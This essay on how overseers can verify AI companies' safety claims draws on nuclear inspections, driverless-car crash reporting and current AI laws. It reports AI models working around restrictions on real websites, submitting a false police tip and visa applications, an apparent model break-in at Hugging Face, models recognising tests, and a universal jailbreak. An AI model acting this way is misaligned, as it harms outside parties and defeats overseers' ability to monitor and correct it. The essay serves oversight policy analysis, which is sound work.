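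Iraq was under these rules in the 1980s, and inspectors who regularly visited its Tuwaitha research centre found the declared fuel in order. But Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium in other buildings at Tuwaitha, where the inspectors had no routine access, and Iraq was building secret enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat. The agency uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War, when inspectors got much wider powers from the UN Security Council and learned where to look from a defector and foreign intelligence.

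The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which a country accepts by separate agreement. More than 140 countries have brought it into force. They must declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit undeclared parts of a site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there on an inspection. They can also ask for access to other places to resolve a question.

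Inspectors can take environmental samples on such visits, usually by wiping surfaces with a cloth. A laboratory can identify enriched uranium from microscopic particles long after the material itself is gone. In 2003 Iran delayed a visit to Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, and extensively renovated the workshop, but samples still contained highly enriched uranium. Iran blamed contamination on second-hand parts from abroad, and the agency's later analysis largely supported this explanation for the highly enriched particles. The samples revealed undeclared work, since Iran had tested centrifuges there, but they could not by themselves show who had enriched the uranium.

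All of this depends on access, which a state can withdraw. Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants, and Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites since. The IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities by that November. But Murphy (2026) later reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

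The most worrying gap concerns 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month, but it has not verified the stockpile since the bombing, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The agency has lost what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material is. Inspectors who return can weigh what they find, but they would still have to work out what happened to the material while they were away. Satellites may show lorries at a tunnel entrance, but not what is in the lorries' containers.

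A site can remain effectively hidden even after it is declared. Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. The agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) states that Iran does not apply modified Code 3.1, which requires countries to report a new plant as soon as they decide to build it.

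Iran argues that monitoring can't resume while the American president threatens further attacks on its nuclear sites, and it wants assurances that nobody will misuse what inspectors learn. These are serious concerns for a country whose plants foreign governments have bombed. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that the duty to accept inspections cannot be suspended and that no technical obstacle remains. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, has said that Tehran now ties the inspectors' return to a wider deal (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). Whatever Iran's motive, the agency can't determine whether Iran has diverted material.

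The United States has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. It is seeking a second source among people who have the access that inspectors have lost.

### Four candidates in AI

Overseers of AI companies have at least four possible second sources. The table shows how the definition applies to each and whether the source covers unreleased models. The Hugging Face break-in exposed a gap in coverage of those models.

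| Possible second source | What the developer can still do | Does it reach unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests of released models | Close a tester's account, record the questions or change the model | No |
| Records of cloud companies and chip makers | Use its own data centres or chips | It may show the computing, but not what the model can do |
| Reports from users and affected third parties | Little, if the reports do not go through the developer | Only if the model affects someone outside |
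| Employees | Limit what staff know, or dismiss them | Yes |

#### Independent tests

Once a model is on sale, an outsider can choose what to ask it and when, which is the nearest AI equivalent of the university's road tests. METR occasionally tests released models this way.

Testing a model through its developer's service leaves the developer some control. The developer receives every question and could train the next version on them. It may also recognise a well-known evaluator's account and could in principle route that account's questions to a more cautious version of the model. Testers can make this harder by also asking the questions from ordinary customer accounts under other names and comparing the answers, unless the terms of service forbid it. Open-weight models are better suited to independent testing, because the developer cannot change a downloaded copy or see the questions.

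Test awareness is harder to avoid. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise a test, but some AI models learn to recognise one without anyone intending it. Test questions that closely resemble real customers' requests would reduce this problem.

An outsider who tests the product tests the model and its safeguards together. If the product refuses to help with a cyberattack, the outsider learns that the safeguards worked that time, but not what the model could do without them. Tests after release also come too late to find harm that a model did inside the company.

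#### Cloud companies and chip makers

Training a large model takes so much computing that somebody else usually knows about it. Suppose a training run needs 10^26 calculations and uses 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 calculations a second but achieving 40% of that in practice. The run takes about 29 days. If the developer rents the chips, the cloud company has bills and usage records for that month, which the developer cannot edit. Chip makers also know how many chips they sold and to whom. Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that governments use cloud companies as record keepers.

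Such records could reveal a large run that a developer left off its list. They are poor evidence of what the run produced, because the same chips can be used to train a model or to answer customers' questions, and usage patterns only partly distinguish the two. Small runs are also easy to miss. A thousand chips running for one day provide about one three-thousandth of the computing in the example. That would hardly stand out on a large customer's bill, but it could be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

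The record keeper may not be independent, either. Google designs its own chips, runs its own cloud and develops models, so this source largely disappears for Google's models. Microsoft and Amazon have invested in developers whose models they host. Their records are more useful than the developer's own, but an overseer should not treat them as coming from a disinterested party.

#### Users and victims

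People harmed by an AI system can report the harm without the developer's permission. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, the victim's own records can confirm or contradict the developer's account, and they may reveal an unreleased model that no outside tester could have bought access to.

Most harms leave weaker traces. A user may not notice that an answer was wrong, and a fraud victim may never know that the criminal used AI. Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported, with the middle half of the estimates between 82% and 98%. Six reports would therefore represent 100 cases at the median rate, and between 33 and 300 across the middle half of the estimates.

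The number of complaints is a bad measure of how common a problem is, and publicity can raise it when nothing else has changed. But six detailed complaints about the same unfamiliar failure can be enough to start an investigation. The overseer should receive complaints directly, because a developer that collects complaints about its own system decides which ones to pass on.

#### Employees

Of the four sources, only employees have regular access to unreleased models. In the English police and the Phoenix hospital, staff told outsiders how their organisations were distorting the figures, and inspectors then measured the extent of the distortion.

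An employee sees only part of a company, may misunderstand it and may have a grievance. Companies also have secrets that staff should keep. But an employer can punish a disclosure for either reason, and outsiders may not be able to tell which.

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Washenko reported the allegation that they had given information to an outside AI safety group (*OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info*, 2026). OpenAI was less specific in public, telling CBS News that an investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

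Korbak, who was METR's technical contact at OpenAI during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, says the company told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but did not put this in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI told Forlini that the three had shown a pattern of misconduct, but did not connect the dismissals with METR or the break-in.

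In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny stepping outside their jobs in their dealings with outsiders. They write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak tried to follow the policies as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. The three also deny leaking information to the press about a new model design that is harder to monitor.

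Wang's case seems different. She says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had received access for recruiting and asked IT to remove it, but IT didn't. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It said the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026).

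The two sides disagree about whether the rules were clear, and outsiders can't settle that without seeing the rules and the messages. Someone can share information in good faith and still break a policy. A company can also enforce a real policy more strictly against people whose disclosures embarrass it, though neither account establishes that this happened.

Whoever is right, other employees who don't know what they may tell an evaluator will probably tell it less. Korbak and his co-authors feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR. Instead, OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded evaluators six weeks later. But Korbak's role shows the limit of using an official contact as a second source, because the company appointed him and could remove him.

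In 2024, current and former employees of leading AI companies published a letter calling for a right to warn about dangers, while OpenAI was under criticism for agreements that stopped departing staff from disparaging it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* covers both. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* describes a researcher who later left and accused OpenAI of suppressing research. OpenAI denied it and said it had expanded its economic research.

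An overseer can use what employees disclose without trusting their judgement. For instance, after a tip that a monitor was off for a week, the overseer can ask for that week's logs, the maintenance record and the names of the people who approved turning it off. The company may have an innocent explanation, but it can no longer rely on the overseer not knowing what to ask for. It may not be required to answer, however.

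## What the law lets overseers demand from AI companies

The European Union (EU), California and New York have passed laws on the most capable AI models, while the US federal government relies on agreements with developers. The table shows who controls coverage under each arrangement as of December 2026.

| Arrangement | What the company has to assess | Who picks the method | Does it cover internal use? | Can the overseer run its own tests? |
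|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Risks of very large-scale harm | The company, within the code's standards | Partly | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks | The company | Yes, through the company's own summaries | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | The company | Yes, in much the same way | No |
| Federal testing | Mainly national security risks, such as cyberattacks | The government | Mostly not, because testing precedes a planned release | Yes, if the company agrees |
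| White House Accord | Whether the company's safety controls work | The company and the auditor it hires | Unclear | No |

### Europe's right to test

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

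The EU AI Act leaves the choice of tests largely to the developer. The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, narrows that choice by requiring every signatory to assess four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories still pick the tests and decide how much risk is acceptable. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed, and companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information.

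On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how an evaluation works. The Commission decides what access it needs and by when, and can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the computers it runs on and "all levels of access granted to employees". It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the tests, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Outsiders who test a model through the developer's ordinary service have no such protection against logging.

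The Commission also picks any outside experts, though developers can object to them. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether the expert had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. The contract test could count against some of the most experienced evaluators, since METR and Apollo Research both worked under agreements with developers in 2026.

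The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the AI Office to consult a board of national representatives before it tests a model. The office can then run tests only to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the company's documents are not enough. It will therefore often read about tests that the company chose instead of running its own.

The main gap in the rules is internal use. The preamble to the Act exempts a model that a company uses purely for its own processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the code, signatories should assess risks throughout a model's life, including the development of a model that will later go on sale. But a developer that kept its most capable model in-house could argue that the rules do not apply to it.

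A company that refuses access risks a fine. Christoph puts the maximum at 1% of worldwide turnover, but Article 101 of the Act lists refusing access among the violations that carry fines of up to 3%. A company with a dangerous model might still prefer a fine to an evaluation. The Commission has a stronger threat in urgent cases, because it can keep a model off the market on first evidence of a violation, before it opens formal proceedings.

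The powers are only four months old, and before the Commission can fine a company it has to open proceedings, send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. Christoph compares these powers with the EU's powers over large online platforms, which took effect in 2023. The Commission soon opened cases against X, TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but none led to a fine in the first year.

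### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to kill more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

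The law lists subjects that a developer's framework must address but doesn't set tests or pass marks. A developer breaks the law if it promises a demanding test and skips it, but not if it never promised the test. This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, although the law requires them to describe their thresholds, and customers may prefer detailed frameworks.

A dispute soon arose over who interprets the promises in a company's published framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyberattack abilities. OpenAI replied that it meant the safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI may have intended that limit, but readers could not have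 known it from the published framework.

California's SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their own models, which European law largely does not. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. The companies design the tests that are summarized. The attorney general can demand records in an investigation, but the law gives no agency the right to test a model.

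Companies can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Some evaluators voluntarily publish similar lists of redactions, but the legal requirement to keep the full version also means an investigator can later compare it with the published one.

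The law also protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks if they report a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It doesn't list outside evaluators, so an employee who tells METR about a switched-off monitor would have a weaker claim to protection than one who tells the state, even if METR would understand the problem sooner.

New York passed its RAISE Act in December 2025 and then amended it to follow California's law closely. It takes effect in January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. New York will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It will also have a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state requires an outside audit, although Illinois does.

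### Federal tests by agreement

In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre within the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as reported in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI can test their models before and after release, and companies may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Tests of such versions show what the model itself can do, which tests of the finished product usually can't.

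In June, President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) told agencies to build a classified test of models' abilities in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

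Under the order, developers can decide whether to take part but can't choose the test. The order expressly rules out any licence or compulsory approval. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer a week, well short of the 20 working days in Europe's code of practice.

In August the White House decided not to publish its framework for these tests, and only a select group of companies would know the details (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Smaller developers were unhappy about this, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). A small company that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether its next model will cross it.

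Even an expert government tester can end up testing a different version of a model from the one released. In April 2026 Britain's AISI tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, after six hours of expert work, found a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets around the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said that its own outside testers had confirmed the repair. But AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), and OpenAI released the model. The repair may well have worked, but AISI had no power to delay the release until it had checked.

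### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed a voluntary agreement. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and a board committee at each company to evaluate the reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

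The promises that Rugaber and his colleagues describe don't let one AI company examine another, although Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals would be motivated inspectors, but each company instead hires its own auditor, who reports to that company's board. Factories in Gujarat had a similar arrangement before the reform there, but their auditors also had to send the results to the regulator.

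The companies have since agreed to hire an auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026, and to adopt minimum standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. But they have set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Defenders can reasonably call the accord a first step, because its text allows for turning the promises into law later. Outsiders can easily verify that a company has hired an auditor, but that doesn't show them how much of the company the auditor can see.

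### Ten years of driverless-car reports

These arrangements are too new to show how well reporting by companies works over time, but driverless cars provide a longer record. Since 2014 California has required companies that test them on public roads to report "disengagements", which occur when the technology fails or a safety driver has to take over. A takeover by the driver counts only if it was needed for safety, and the company decides whether it was.

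Google, whose car project became Waymo, reported 341 disengagements in its first 14 months, including 69 in which a driver had taken over for safety. Its drivers had taken control thousands of times, but Google replayed such events in a simulator and left out those in which it judged that the car would have coped. This is a sensible way to separate real failures from a driver's caution, though it also made the public figure depend on a simulator that only Google could run.

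Apple's reports show how much the definition of a disengagement matters. When Apple counted almost every disengagement, it reported more than one per mile. From July 2018 it counted only "important" ones, those that might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation, and reported 28 in about 56,000 miles, or one every 2,000 miles. The cars may also have improved, but that alone could not explain a two-thousandfold drop in one summer.

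The choice of roads also affects the figures. A company that tests on quiet suburban streets will have fewer disengagements than one that tests in central San Francisco, even with the same technology. The reports cover only testing, so a car no longer appears in them once it enters commercial service.

### Which crashes count

The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), chose to collect reports of crashes, which are harder for companies to exclude through their own definitions. Since June 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system such as Tesla's Autopilot, was running at the time or up to 30 seconds before. Police and victims know about many of these crashes, so a company that left one out would risk being caught.

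But the order covers only crashes the company hears about. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 crashes that meet the definition. One maker's cars send it crash data automatically, so it learns of 90. The other relies on customer complaints and learns of 20. If both report every crash they know about, the company with better monitoring looks 4.5 times as dangerous. NHTSA warns users of its data about this problem.

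In 2025 NHTSA relaxed the order to reduce paperwork. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash. They must report a minor crash of an automated vehicle only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, and they no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle was towed. These changes are defensible, since a scraped bumper reveals little about safety, but a fall in reported crashes after June 2025 could come from the new reporting criteria alone.

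Companies can also withhold parts of a report from the public as confidential. Tesla has done so with its crash descriptions, so the public can see the date, place and severity of a crash but can't judge whether the software was at fault. Waymo sued in 2022 to stop California from releasing details of how its cars handle emergencies, and won. NHTSA can still read the confidential descriptions, so withholding them mainly hinders outsiders, but late reports hinder the regulator too. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had reported many crashes months after they happened. Tesla blamed an error in its data collection.

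### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met state and federal officials the next day. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, according to a law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate, but nobody from Cruise mentioned it in the meetings. The staff had planned to show the video without describing the dragging, and a poor internet connection interrupted the playback. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it saw the footage only up to the first stop and learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written crash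 report to NHTSA.

Cruise told officials the truth about the first impact, and a back-check of that part would have found nothing wrong. It left out the seconds in which the car, rather than a human driver, made the worst decision. Cruise held the only full recording. The law firm found no proof that Cruise's leaders had intended to deceive regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards officials. In a later criminal case, however, the company admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation.

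Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 in the criminal case. The total of about $2.1 million was trivial for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. On 24 October 2023, California did Cruise far more harm by suspending its permits to run cars without a driver. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. The chief executive resigned in November, and General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business a year later.

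California could do this because a driverless car needs a permit. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a permit to release an AI model. A developer that gave California an equally incomplete account of an incident would risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than Cruise paid.

### Incidents only the company can see

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic found the cases by reviewing its own records, whereas a vehicle crash at least leaves a victim and a police report. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal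 evaluations.

In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). The police had the tip all along, but someone had marked it as spam, and nothing about it showed that an AI model had sent it. So victims' records are a useful second source only if the victims can recognise what happened.

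Existing law would probably not have required Anthropic to report the tip. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths and injuries after a model escapes control or someone steals its weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires, for example, a death, serious damage or a disruption of critical infrastructure. A false tip that nobody acted on meets neither definition. But a model that ignores a restriction on a police website might also ignore one at a power company, so overseers would want to know about harmless cases too.

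The federal government reacted within days. According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic test model had also submitted visa applications, which prompted the first action of Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The task force told companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behaviour. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force also warned them it would not tolerate "delayed notification". Emil Michael, one of the task force's leaders, is to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

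Any incident-reporting law has to set when the deadline starts. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, so a developer that rarely reads its logs discovers few incidents and faces no deadline for the ones it misses. Starting the deadline at the incident itself would give developers a reason to search their logs quickly, but it would also punish a company that searched carefully and still found something late. Anthropic looked worse than companies that disclosed nothing, although those companies may have had similar incidents and not looked for them. Requiring developers to review a fixed share of their logs every month would make that comparison fairer than a deadline alone would.

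Victims who learn of an incident can sue. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face break-in, under a state computer crime law, and that the plaintiffs argue it is no defence that the model acted on its own. American courts can order a defendant to hand over relevant records before trial, so plaintiffs can obtain information that no AI regulator has requested. But lawsuits usually take years, and many settlements keep the records private.

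### Should governments choose the tests?

Letting companies choose the definitions distorted the disengagement reports, which is a good argument for having governments decide what to measure. A government can give every company the same test and keep the questions secret. The NSA also knows more about cyberattacks than almost any outside evaluator and can use that knowledge in its classified test.

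The government can keep the test questions secret without hiding everything else. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that the public will not learn which companies the federal framework covers, what the criteria are or how any model did. The public then can't tell whether a developer passed the test, failed it or never took it. Londoño accepts that some details could help attackers, and suggests withholding only those. Publishing the definition of a covered model, at least, is very unlikely to help an attacker.

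Londoño also worries that if nobody outside can check the results, a company with friends in government might pass when it shouldn't, and one that had fallen out with officials might fail. Officials can also quickly change who runs the tests. In April 2026 the Commerce Department reportedly dropped Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as the next head of CAISI when he was already being prepared for the job. This is not evidence that anyone tampered with a test.

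A government may have its own reasons to want good results, as Argentina's did with inflation. Rugaber and his colleagues report that on the day Trump signed the accord, he promised never to stifle AI's growth and described a race with China that has no second place. An administration with that aim has less reason to look for a fault that would delay an American model. European officials have different incentives but could also hesitate to keep a popular product off the market.

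Experts are scarce on both sides of the Atlantic. Christoph describes the EU unit for the riskiest models as small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Without enough experts, even a regulator with full access to a model may end up rerunning the developer's own tests because it has no better ones.

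Fixed rules also become outdated quickly. The European and Californian thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 calculations are a simple way to decide which models to cover. But if better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year, a model that takes 10^26 calculations in 2026 would have an equally capable successor in 2029 that takes 3.7 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds. Tests also stop being useful once every new model passes them. The Commission can update its threshold without a new law, and Trump's order directs agencies to maintain their test as well as develop it, but someone has to notice when the threshold or test is no longer useful.

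These weaknesses are a reason to keep particular tests out of the law, but they don't justify letting developers choose all of them. Europe's rules establish the right of access and let the Commission decide case by case what to test. This avoids mandating a test that may be useless within a year, but it relies heavily on a small office that gained the power to test models only four months ago.
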